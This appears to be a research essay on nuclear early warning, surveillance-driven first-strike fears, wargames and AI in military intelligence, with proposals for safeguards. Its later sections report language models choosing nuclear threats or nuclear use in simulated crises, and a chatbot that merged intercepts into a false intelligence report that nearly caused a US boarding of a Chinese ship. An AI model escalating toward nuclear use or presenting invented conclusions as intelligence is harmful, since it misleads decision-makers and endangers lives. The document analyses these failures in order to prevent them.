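The clearest case of deliberate restraint is from 2019, when Trump stopped a strike that the military was ready to carry out. It is less clear that Russia held back deliberately. Putin may have kept silent about the airfields to avoid pressure for a stronger response, or because he was embarrassed. Nuclear use would also have been far out of proportion to a damaged radar or a dozen aircraft, so Russia hardly needed unusual self-control to avoid it.

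Neither Ukraine nor Iran had nuclear weapons, which probably best explains the limited responses to their attacks. It is not a full explanation, because Russian officials suspected American involvement and still did little. Starchak concludes that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response within a local conventional war. That is reasonable for attacks on this scale, but four incidents cannot rule out a small risk. If each had carried a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance that none of them led to it.

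### A war between two major nuclear powers

If the United States itself attacked a Russian radar, Russia would start from a much higher estimate of the chance of a first strike, as in the bottom row of the table, because the United States has a large nuclear arsenal and known plans for destroying enemy missiles. Even if the attack had a believable conventional reason, Russia might still see a 10 percent chance that a nuclear attack was coming, and it would have fewer working sensors to check with.

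A country could also lose its backup sensors quickly. Ukraine attacked two Russian radars in one week, but a major power might attack many sensors in a few hours, using cyber weapons as well as missiles. Acton wrote in 2018 that the United States would soon rely on just six satellites to detect a nuclear attack. An American general had acknowledged in 2014 that losing even one satellite could leave gaps in coverage. The tracking satellites now on order should make the American system harder to blind. Russia has few warning satellites, according to Starchak, and no radars outside its territory.

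Some precautions would themselves be dangerous. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, Carnegie, 2018) suggests that if Russia lost its warning satellites, it might begin the launch sequence for its land-based missiles. It could then fire them at very short notice if its radars were destroyed or detected an attack. China would face similar pressure if it came to depend on early warning counterstrike.

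More sensors may also become worth attacking in a conventional war. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives the example of conventionally armed hypersonic gliders, which early-warning radars would largely miss but satellites could detect at launch. If the United States used such weapons against Russia, it would have a new reason to attack Russian warning satellites, even if those satellites had previously played no part in conventional war.

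Restraint would also be harder for a leader who had just lost several warning satellites to a nuclear-armed enemy, because waiting would put the country's own nuclear forces at risk. Trump could call off the 2019 strike with little risk because Iran could not threaten American nuclear forces. Acton and colleagues found that experts in Russia and China generally did not regard inadvertent escalation as a serious danger. They argue that this belief makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who hold it take fewer precautions in peacetime and are quicker to see hostile intent in a war.

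## Experiments and wargames on surveillance and vulnerable nuclear forces

Researchers can rerun an invented crisis with one detail changed, which they cannot do with rare real incidents such as the attacks on Russian radars. In a wargame, players act as a government or its advisers, discuss a scenario and choose a response. In a survey experiment, people read a scenario alone and answer questions about it. If researchers randomly assign participants to versions of a scenario that differ in only one detail, a consistent gap between the responses probably comes from that difference.

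Several experiments have tested parts of the argument about surveillance and first strikes, but none isolates the central step, in which a government sees an opponent's surveillance and wrongly concludes that a first strike is coming. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Watching an opponent that uses AI

The closest study is CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which describes games played in early 2023. The 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a territorial dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. The organizers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave one an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other group knew that Purple used AI but not how. Everything else was the same, including Purple's scripted moves. After an initial crisis, Purple fired missiles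 at Green's ally, and in the last round it attacked Green's own airfields, intelligence satellites and early-warning radars.

In the first round, players in both groups wanted to send more surveillance to the region. Those who knew about Purple's AI recognized that its warning systems might misclassify the extra sensors as deliberate escalation. They thought this unlikely, because states often step up surveillance and seldom go to war, so a system trained on past cases should treat the change as routine. Some players in the other group worried that Purple would feel pressure to deploy forces of its own, but they decided the information was worth the risk.

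The players' argument about training data is sensible, but it depends on designers letting the system learn how often surveillance leads to war. The KGB instead chose its indicators assuming that an attack was coming. Designers might also set a system to raise the alarm at a low probability of attack, because missing a real attack would be disastrous.

In the last round, players who did not know how Purple used AI chose stronger conventional attacks than players who did. In the first round, 60 percent of their choices were medium-strength steps, often meant to test Purple's capabilities and resolve, compared with 36 percent in the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military measures, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

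CSIS concludes that the players' reasoning runs counter to the claim that AI creates a security dilemma, but the game cannot support so broad a conclusion. Both groups faced an opponent with AI and differed only in how much they knew about it. With about 15 people in each group, a statistical test would usually miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation. The players also conducted the surveillance against a scripted opponent, so the game could not test whether a real opponent would misread it. The discussions do suggest that experienced officials can order more surveillance even when they foresee that it will alarm an opponent.

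### Losing a drone or a crew

Shooting down a surveillance aircraft can also lead to a crisis. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) compared reactions to the loss of a drone and of a crewed aircraft. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. The 28 players, who had military experience, formed seven teams and had 30 minutes to plan an American response. Four teams lost a Predator drone, and the other three lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board.

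All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen to strike anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. Players who had lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." Two of the teams that had lost a crew also planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

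Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it had a pilot, even if the pilot was captured or rescued. Together, the games and the survey are fairly good evidence for the effect Trump described after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019.

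They are much weaker evidence about the country under surveillance, because all the players were on the side that had lost the aircraft. A drone can photograph a missile base as well as a crewed plane can, so the country being watched may be just as afraid even if the drone's owner reacts more calmly to losing it. Some of the milder responses might even seem more threatening than the original flight to a government worried about its mobile launchers. One team planned to escort later drones with fighter jets, and another planned a further reconnaissance flight to show resolve. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg also found evidence that players are more willing to shoot drones down because they think retaliation is unlikely. The experiments do not show whether the extra shootdowns would outweigh the milder responses.

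### Weaknesses in nuclear command

A state can also lose its ability to retaliate if an opponent disables the computers and communications that carry launch orders. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame on this risk with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71 percent of the players were American, and 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts.

Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power facing an equally strong neighbor. In the milder crisis, the neighbor stirred up a revolt and took control of a disputed region. In the severe one, it invaded and was considering a preemptive nuclear attack. The researchers randomly assigned teams to learn of a weakness, an exploit, both, or neither. The weakness meant that the enemy could probably disable the team's nuclear command system. The exploit was a way of hacking the enemy's system that would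 probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons. The two descriptions were nearly identical, and both left it uncertain how long the effect would last.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Planned a cyberattack on nuclear command in the severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | About 30% of teams without an exploit | 0% |
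| Only a weakness of its own | 28% | About 30% of teams without an exploit | 0% |
| Only an exploit | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both | 38% | 92% | 11% |

Nearly a third of the teams without an exploit invented one and included it in their plans. No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis.

If the four groups were about the same size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit. If exploits made no difference, that would happen less than once in 500 times. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is much less certain, since it amounts to about three teams.

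The exploit also encouraged other attacks. In the severe crisis, 43 teams described a plan to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included hacking its command system. Nineteen combined the hacking with attacks by other means, such as air strikes. Many players considered a cyberattack less escalatory because it was covert. One team with the exploit planned to hack the command system, destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons with conventional attacks and then force the enemy to surrender.

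Among players whose own system had a weakness and who had no exploit to use against their opponent, 60 percent in the milder crisis and 48 percent in the severe one thought the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's capabilities is more dangerous than fear about one's weaknesses. This counts against the idea that a vulnerable state will rush to strike first, and supports the concern that a state will attack when it thinks it can disarm its opponent.

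The conclusion about fear may not apply to surveillance. The enemy's exploit would have prevented a team from launching its weapons, and some players said they held back because they doubted the weapons would work. Launchers that an enemy has found still work until they are hit, so their owner has a stronger reason to fire early. The finding about opportunity probably applies better, because accurate tracking and a cyber exploit both make a disarming attack look feasible. But the exploit, which was described as highly effective, was itself a weapon, whereas a state that has found a launcher still has to destroy it.

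### Automation as an answer to vulnerability

Some vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system. Under that order, a computer failure that looked like an attack could start a nuclear war.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated nuclear launch system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it also found no working link to the leadership, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the system as defensive because it was meant to guarantee retaliation even if a first strike killed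 the country's leaders.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports their experiments in full. They concern an offensive use of automation. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. Putin controls the launch in one version, while in the other AI launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the threat is in place.

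In two experiments, members of the British public each saw one version. In the third, members of the British Parliament saw both versions in random order. The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automated. The exact percentages for the members of Parliament come from an earlier draft, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*.

| Measure | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060 people) | Members of Parliament, 2024 (117 people) |
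|---|---|---|---|
| Judged chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Judged chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

The 2023 version stated explicitly that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later experiments left this out, which may partly explain why they found a weaker effect on support for defying the threat.

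In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. This obscures an important difference between the groups, because the politicians became less willing to defy Russia but did not think it more likely to carry out its threat. They may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have expected automation to make backing down easier to explain to voters, but the experiment does not show which.

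A state that automates because it fears a first strike would be threatening to retaliate for a nuclear attack. That threat is already much easier to believe than a threat to use nuclear weapons to keep NATO out of Estonia, so automation may add less credibility. The risk of accident would remain, and it would depend heavily on what triggers the system. Dead Hand waited for nuclear explosions, while the system in the experiment reacted to early-warning data, which can be false. The experiments measured only what people thought about accidents, so they cannot show how often such a system would fail.

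### Crises played by language models

Some researchers now give similar scenarios to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was an option. With these variations and five repeats of every question, they collected about 380,000 answers.

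In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. The added sentences raised the share for three models, but those sentences always mentioned both a threat to survival and a nuclear strike, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing for only 43 percent of the escalation questions.

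Jensen and colleagues did not vary how closely one country watched another, and their review of earlier simulations includes none that did. The review does describe a simulation by the strategy researcher Kenneth Payne, in which models led opposing states through a nuclear crisis. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, Payne had each model reflect on the situation, forecast what would happen, and then act. An experiment on surveillance could use the same sequence, because the forecast would show whether a model predicted an attack before it chose a response.

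Even so, a model's answer is poor evidence of what a president or general would do. Models are trained on many texts about nuclear strategy, including the theories that researchers want to test, and may repeat them. These simulations are more useful as evidence about the advice governments might get if they consult such models in a crisis.

### How well players stand in for leaders

Ordinary people and officials often react to a change in a scenario in similar ways. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments, where the effect went in the same direction for both groups in over 98 percent of cases and was similar in size in almost 90 percent. But in their own results, automation changed what the public believed and not what the politicians did, which is a reason not to rely too much on this similarity. Other studies have found that officials and the public differ widely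 in their basic support for using nuclear weapons.

Experience helps, but even experienced players face no real stakes. Lin-Greenberg notes that players may take more risks than they would in an actual crisis, because nobody dies and there is little time. They may also take fewer risks, because they know researchers are watching and may want to look responsible. Groups may restrain their members more than real governments do. One player in the cyber wargame reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of state for wanting to use nuclear weapons. An American president's advisers cannot overrule or impeach the president in the middle of a crisis.

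The share of teams that used nuclear weapons in a game is therefore a bad estimate of the chance of nuclear war. Differences between groups are more reliable because many of these distortions affect all the groups, though they may not affect them equally. A game can easily offer players an attractive opportunity, such as an exploit, but it can hardly make them fear that their families will be dead within half an hour. The finding that vulnerable teams held back is therefore weaker than the finding that teams with an exploit became more aggressive.

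Short games also leave out suspicion that builds slowly. Players in the cyber wargame had about three hours and faced an opponent with no history, while Soviet officers reported signs of an American attack for years. Most players in these studies were also American or British. Chinese or Russian officers might interpret the same satellite differently because of what they already believe about the United States.

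### An experiment on the central claim

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls on governments and other funders to support more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear risk. Such a wargame could directly test whether AI-based surveillance is read as preparation for a first strike by putting players in charge of the country under surveillance.

Every team would read that its opponent has the same satellites, drone flights and image-recognition software. Only the opponent's stated purpose and the survivability of the team's own missiles would vary. Half the teams would read that the opponent says it is watching for signs of an attack, and half that it says it wants to be able to destroy missiles before launch. Within each half, some teams would learn that their tunnels and decoys would save most of their missiles, and others that almost none would survive a first strike.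 The script would specify that the opponent is not planning an attack, so any team expecting one would be wrong.

The teams would estimate the chance that the opponent was preparing a first strike before choosing what to do. Without the estimate, researchers could not tell whether a team that sent its launchers out of their garrisons had misread the surveillance or was just being careful.

| Possible result | What it would suggest |
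|---|---|
| Exposed teams expect an attack more often, whatever the opponent says | Vulnerability leads to misreading, and statements of purpose do little to prevent it |
| Only the stated purpose changes what teams expect | Governments could reduce the danger by explaining their surveillance |
| Exposed teams disperse their launchers without expecting an attack more often | Teams take precautions without misreading the surveillance |
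| Neither condition changes what teams expect or do | The argument is weaker than theory suggests, or the game did not frighten anyone |

Other teams would play without reports of surveillance, to show how much of the fear came from vulnerability alone. To measure the effect of AI, researchers could tell some teams that human analysts had found their launchers just as quickly and accurately. If those teams were less afraid than teams told that AI had found their launchers, the difference would come from the label "AI" itself.

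If 30 percent of protected teams and 45 percent of exposed teams raised their nuclear alert, such an experiment would need about 320 teams to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly three times as many as in the cyber wargame. Detecting an equally large difference in how well a reassuring statement worked for protected and exposed teams would take about 1,280 teams. A more practical approach would be to test the main effects in a survey of several thousand people, including as many officers and officials as possible, and use a smaller number of team games to learn how players reached their decisions.

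Some games could then have a live team on each side. If exposed teams dispersed their launchers, the watching teams would have to judge whether the movement meant an attack was coming. Researchers could record both sides' estimates of the chance of attack after every move and see whether they rose together, as Schelling's model of imperfect warning predicts.

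## Technical safeguards against false warning and misread surveillance

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to an intelligence report, it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The report was false. An analyst had written it with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CNN first reported the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), citing four anonymous sources.

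### How the false report spread

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) explains that the analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and drew a conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which went out to the rest of the military. The report looked like any other, so readers had no obvious reason to suspect that its central claim came from a chatbot. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026).

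Officials found the mistake only just before the planned operation, when they examined the evidence behind the report. By then military planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, according to CNN passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, and China might only have protested, but boarding a ship by force could have led to shooting.

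The Pentagon and the command's Pacific branch did not respond to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Feng's article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes Chinese analysts but no government officials.

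The false report concerned a cargo, not a first strike, and nothing in CNN's account suggests that anyone thought China was about to attack. But it was the kind of intelligence report on which strategic warning usually rests. Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, applies to missiles in flight, so it would not have stopped this report and would not necessarily stop a similar one about a rival moving warheads out of storage.

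### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a state makes a million assessments of whether an opponent is preparing to attack, and the opponent really is preparing in 100 of them. A detector that catches 99 percent of the real cases and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the others would produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only about 1 percent of its alarms would be correct, even though most people would call the detector 99 percent accurate.

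The state can require several detectors to agree before it raises an alarm. This prevents many more false alarms if the detectors make their mistakes independently.

| Detectors that must agree | Real cases caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Three | 97 | 1 | 99% |

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. An alarm is 99 times as likely when an attack is being prepared as when it isn't, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 99. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to about 1 to 101 after one alarm, and are close to even after two. If the second detector gives no alarm after the first one does, that divides the odds by 99 and returns them to 1 to 9,999.

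The starting rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high for nuclear attacks. A system that made an assessment every ten minutes would make 52,560 a year, so that rate would mean about five real preparations for attack every year. If one occurred every 50 years, the rate would be about 1 in 2.6 million. Two independent alarms together would then be right only about once in 270 times, and three together about a quarter of the time.

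In a crisis the starting rate is higher, so leaders have good reason to take the same alarm more seriously. If the rate is 1 in 100, one alarm implies even odds of an attack, and two imply a 99 percent chance. But leaders may think they are in such a crisis partly because of reports from the same software. They would count one mistake twice if a misread satellite image first persuaded them that war was likely and then set off an alarm.

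### Detectors that share a mistake

The improvement from 1 to 50 percent depends on the two detectors' false alarms being independent. Suppose instead that some of the first detector's false alarms have a cause that always triggers the second one too. The next table shows the results in that case, with the same starting rate of 1 in 10,000 and the same requirement that both detectors agree.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False alarms left | Chance that an alarm is right |
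|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% |
| 1% | 199 | 33% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,049 | 2% |
| All | 9,999 | 1% |

Even a small overlap in false alarms removes most of the benefit of adding a second detector. When the two detectors share a tenth of their false alarms, confirmation by the second raises the chance that an alarm is right from 1 percent to only 8 percent.

Programs that read data from physically very different sensors, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, could share a supplier, a base model, a set of simulated attacks used for training or the same out-of-date map. If a chatbot that reads intercepts has already been given the conclusion of a program that reads satellite images, the chatbot's agreement adds almost no evidence, even though the two look like different sources.

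Something similar happened with the Chinese ship. Public information and secret intercepts might have served as checks on each other, but one chatbot merged them into a single claim for the reader. The second use of AI changed only the wording of that claim.

### Keeping the evidence visible

Two American false alarms show why a warning center should be able to see each sensor's data separately. On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario got into the live computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defense command, and displays showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none of them had detected anything. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made warning displays show constantly changing numbers of nonexistent missiles, while the sensors themselves showed nothing unusual.

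In both cases the error arose after the data had left the sensors. A program that combines the data can fail in the same way, so officers need access to each sensor that bypasses the program. This is why the researchers who worry about Chinese data fusion look for signs of separate algorithms.

If sensors are kept separate, analysts may miss faint signals that mean something only in combination. A state can reduce that risk by using the fused result to decide where to look, and separate sensors to decide whether an attack is real. The screen should also show whether a radar is working but detecting nothing, which is strong evidence against an attack, or has stopped working, which could be the result of a fault or sabotage. If a state strictly required two sensors to confirm an attack, an enemy that knew this could try to block every warning by disabling one of them.

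The display should also give calibrated probabilities. A system is calibrated if about 90 percent of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 90 percent turn out to be real. A program trained on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary days will not be calibrated for ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer. After an alarm from the detector in the first table, it would report a 99 percent probability of attack, when the correct figure is 1 percent. Its developers can correct for this only if they have a rough estimate of how rare attacks are. Nobody can check the correction against real nuclear attacks, so a range such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000" would reflect the uncertainty better than one precise number.

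Officers must also be able to trace each claim to its source. RYaN's readers in Moscow could not tell that a report had come from a newspaper. An AI-written report could link each statement to the dated intercept or image behind it and mark every conclusion that a machine drew. This would also expose circular reporting, in which two apparently separate reports repeat one original. Someone must still open the links and check the sources, because a chatbot can attach a real document to a claim the document doesn't support. For the Chinese ship, a useful rule would have required a second analyst to read the manifest intelligence before anyone sent out the report.

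The date of the data matters because data that was accurate when collected can mislead later. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), three US senators cited public reports that an AI targeting system had relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, Iran.

### Testing for events that have never happened

Engineers can measure false alarms fairly well, because there is plenty of peacetime data. Even so, rare errors take a lot of testing. If a test produces no errors in n independent trials, the true error rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about

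3 ÷ n.

To show that two detectors both raise a false alarm in fewer than 1 of 10,000 harmless cases, testers would need about 30,000 trials with no joint false alarm. Testing each detector separately and multiplying their false alarm rates takes far fewer trials, but it assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, which the test is supposed to establish. Testers should therefore give both detectors the same difficult cases, such as sunlit clouds, large military exercises and civilian rocket launches, and count how often both fail.

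About 300 successful trials are enough to support a detection rate of 99 percent, but the attacks in those trials have to be simulated. The results therefore show only that the system recognizes the types of attack its designers imagined. A separate team should try to deceive the system, both by hiding an attack and by making harmless activity look like one. A third country or a terrorist group might want to cause a false alarm during a crisis between two nuclear powers.

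Tests can also cause false warnings, as in 1979. The Air Force afterwards built a separate facility so that it no longer had to run test scenarios on the live system. AI adds another risk, because a model that keeps learning from operational data could learn from an exercise as if it were real. It is safer to freeze a warning model, test that exact version, and test again after every update, although a frozen model falls behind changes in the opponent's forces between updates.

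### Giving people time to disagree

A human reviewer can work like another independent detector. If the reviewer confirms 90 percent of real alarms and rejects 90 percent of false ones, a confirmation multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 9. If two independent alarms together are right half the time, they are right about nine times out of ten once the reviewer confirms them. However, the reviewer also rejects a tenth of real alarms. Review is worthless if the reviewer accepts whatever the computer shows, because the odds don't change.

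To do better, the reviewer needs evidence that the computer has not already summarized, the authority to stop the process, and enough time. People had all three with the Chinese ship, though they used them late. A ship moves slowly, and the forces could turn back. An analyst had asked the questions, commanders had read the report, and crews had flown the planes, so requiring human approval at each step would have changed nothing until somebody examined the evidence.

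Missile warning allows much less time. Chinese leaders who waited for radar confirmation of an American attack would have perhaps 7 to 12 minutes. Better software can save a minute or two of analysis, which the state can use either to review the warning or to launch sooner. A government that buys AI to speed up its response will probably use the time to launch sooner.

Too many false alarms also make reviewers less careful. A detector that made an assessment every ten minutes, with a 1 percent false alarm rate, would produce about 525 false alarms a year, or ten a week. After a few months, most reviewers would expect the next alarm to be false, and they would nearly always be right. Realistic drills can show whether reviewers still examine the evidence, as long as drill alerts cannot reach the forces that would carry out a launch.

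### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe system goes into a harmless state when part of it breaks, which for nuclear weapons means not launching. A fail-safe review examines nuclear forces, warning systems and communications for ways a fault, cyberattack, mistake or unauthorized act could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The United States conducted one from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Congress ordered another independent review in the defense act for fiscal year 2022.

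A review of a warning system that uses AI would have some new questions to ask:

- Which models, suppliers and data sets do supposedly separate sensors share?
- When a sensor goes silent, does the estimated chance of an attack go up?
- Can operators still assess an attack if they switch the AI off?
- Can text from a chatbot enter a warning report without a label?
- Who can change the software in a crisis, and who tests the change?

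The second question is the hardest. A state that fears a disarming strike has a reason to treat lost contact as a sign of attack. The Soviet Dead Hand system did this, but it also waited for signs of nuclear explosions. If lost contact alone raised the alarm, a power failure could cause a false warning of attack.

Reviews cost far less than satellites, and a state can carry one out without any other state's agreement. They work best before a design is fixed. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) describes the United States, Russia and China as modernizing their nuclear forces while recognizing the promise of AI, so this is a good time for all three to conduct reviews. The main obstacle is secrecy, because reviewers need access to a country's most closely guarded systems, and a list of the weaknesses they find would be very valuable to an enemy.

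### American policy and practice

American policy keeps people in charge of nuclear use. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress declared in the defense act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. Neither statement sets a maximum rate of false alarms or requires that sensors be independent.

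The Pentagon's general principles for AI come closer to the safeguards above, since they require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable. But the Pentagon has recently emphasized speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy intended to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models at every classification level, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Schuler adds that the strategy also covers intelligence and the "kill chain", and that the military has no single standard for verifying information that AI produces. Organizations use different tools under different safety rules.

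In 2022, the Pentagon chose an office to oversee responsible use of AI. By February 2026, that office had filled 3 of its 10 authorized positions, according to a study by the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, who raised the Minab strike, asked for inspectors general to investigate both it and the case of the Chinese ship. In their letter, they also criticized the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's 2024 directive on AI in national security. IANS notes that nothing the senators released independently establishes either failure. All three are Democrats and relied on press reports, but their request is reasonable even if some details turn out to be wrong.

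This is evidence of weak checks on ordinary intelligence work, not that missile warning has become unreliable. Separate crews run missile warning under stricter rules, including dual phenomenology. The weak point is more likely to be the intelligence that reaches leaders before any missile launch. If it persuades them that an attack is coming, they will interpret radar data with that expectation.

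### What an opponent can see

All the safeguards described so far help a state avoid misreading others, but they do little to stop others from misreading it. If Washington made its software perfectly calibrated, Chinese planners would not see the difference, and if they did, they might worry that the United States had become better at finding launchers. To avoid being misread, a state has to change something its opponent can observe or reduce the harm its surveillance could do.

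Preventing false warnings can conflict with preventing surveillance from being misread. A drone near a missile base may supply the image that disproves a false alarm, and a state that moves the drone away to reassure the other side can no longer get that image. Before moving it, the state should make sure that it has another independent way to check alarms.

Promises about software are especially hard to verify. If a state announced that its image-recognition program would count launchers but not report their coordinates, it could remove that limit in minutes with an update. An inspector would have to examine the program to check the limit, and that would show the opponent how to fool it. A digital fingerprint could prove that the inspected copy matched the one on a particular computer, but not that there was no other copy elsewhere. Physical limits are more convincing because they take longer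 to change.

### Separating nuclear warning from targeting

A state could reserve some satellites and radars for nuclear warning and keep them off the networks that guide weapons. An enemy in a conventional war would then have little reason to attack them, and less reason to see them as part of a first-strike force. American warning satellites worked roughly this way until the mid-1980s.

Separating warning satellites from other military systems has a serious drawback, because missile defenses need the satellites' data, and so do troops who want notice of an incoming conventional missile. A state that wanted both separation and missile defense would have to buy two sets of sensors. At the price of the July 2026 order for Golden Dome, a second set of 36 tracking satellites would cost up to another $1.75 billion, excluding launches and ground stations. Golden Dome is instead linking warning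 and defense more closely.

An opponent could verify part of the arrangement. It can follow satellites in their orbits and may learn roughly what sensors they carry. The sharpest detail a telescope can make out is approximately

1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the mirror.

Diffraction prevents a warning satellite 36,000 km up, with a mirror half a meter wide and observing infrared light of 2.7 micrometers, from resolving details smaller than about 240 meters. Such a satellite can see a missile's hot exhaust but cannot pick out a parked launcher 20 meters long. That would take a mirror about 6 meters wide, nearly as large as the James Webb Space Telescope's, which an opponent would probably notice. At a height of 1,000 km, the half-meter mirror could in principle resolve about 7 meters. Moving missile tracking to low orbits therefore removes much of an opponent's reassurance that the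 satellites cannot find its launchers, even if the actual sensors are coarser.

The opponent cannot see where the data go once they reach the ground. A cable between the warning center and the targeting center would undo the separation, and satellite photographs would not show it.

Separation would also make any attack on a warning sensor more alarming, as at Orsk. It still seems worthwhile for the few sensors that a country's nuclear warning depends on most, since losing those would be dangerous whatever the attacker intended. For the rest, many cheap, partly overlapping sensors may be safer than strict separation.

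### Keeping drones and submarines at a distance

A state could also keep its surveillance drones away from missile garrisons and submarine bases. Drones that already stay outside the opponent's airspace would lose less coverage than it might seem. From a height of 18 km the horizon is about 480 km away, so a drone that stayed 200 km outside a border could still see up to 280 km beyond it over flat ground. Hills would block much of that view, and a small or distant base might no longer be visible. This is one of the easier limits to verify because the opponent can check the distance with ordinary air-defense radar. But the opponent would know that the drone could still see far into its territory, so the main benefit is a lower chance of a shootdown or a border incident.

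Satellites cannot keep their distance, because their orbits carry them over most countries, but their operators could stop using them over certain regions. An opponent could partly verify this for radar satellites, since a receiver on the ground can record when a radar beam passes over it. Camera satellites emit no such beam. The watching state would also lose its best view of launchers leaving their garrisons, and therefore its best evidence that they had not left. Few governments would accept this in a crisis, and commercial satellites would continue to take pictures anyway.

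At sea the drawbacks would be greater. If the US Navy kept its attack submarines out of the waters where Chinese or Russian missile submarines patrol, it would avoid sinking one by accident, a danger Posen described during the Cold War. But the opponent's attack submarines could then shelter in those waters and come out to sink ships. A navy at war would be reluctant to allow this, though it might agree to stay out of a small area near the main bases.

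The opponent could hardly verify even that limit. A quiet submarine is useful because nobody can tell where it is, and proving that it stayed out of an area would mean revealing where it was. Small underwater drones are no easier to find. The limit could still reduce accidents if the navy obeyed it, but it would do little to reassure an opponent that did not already trust the navy.

### Making forces harder to destroy

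The state under surveillance can also protect itself with measures such as decoys, quieter submarines, more mobile launchers and several separate ways to send orders. These measures do not require it to trust its opponent's promises, and they reduce the harm from the opponent's mistakes.

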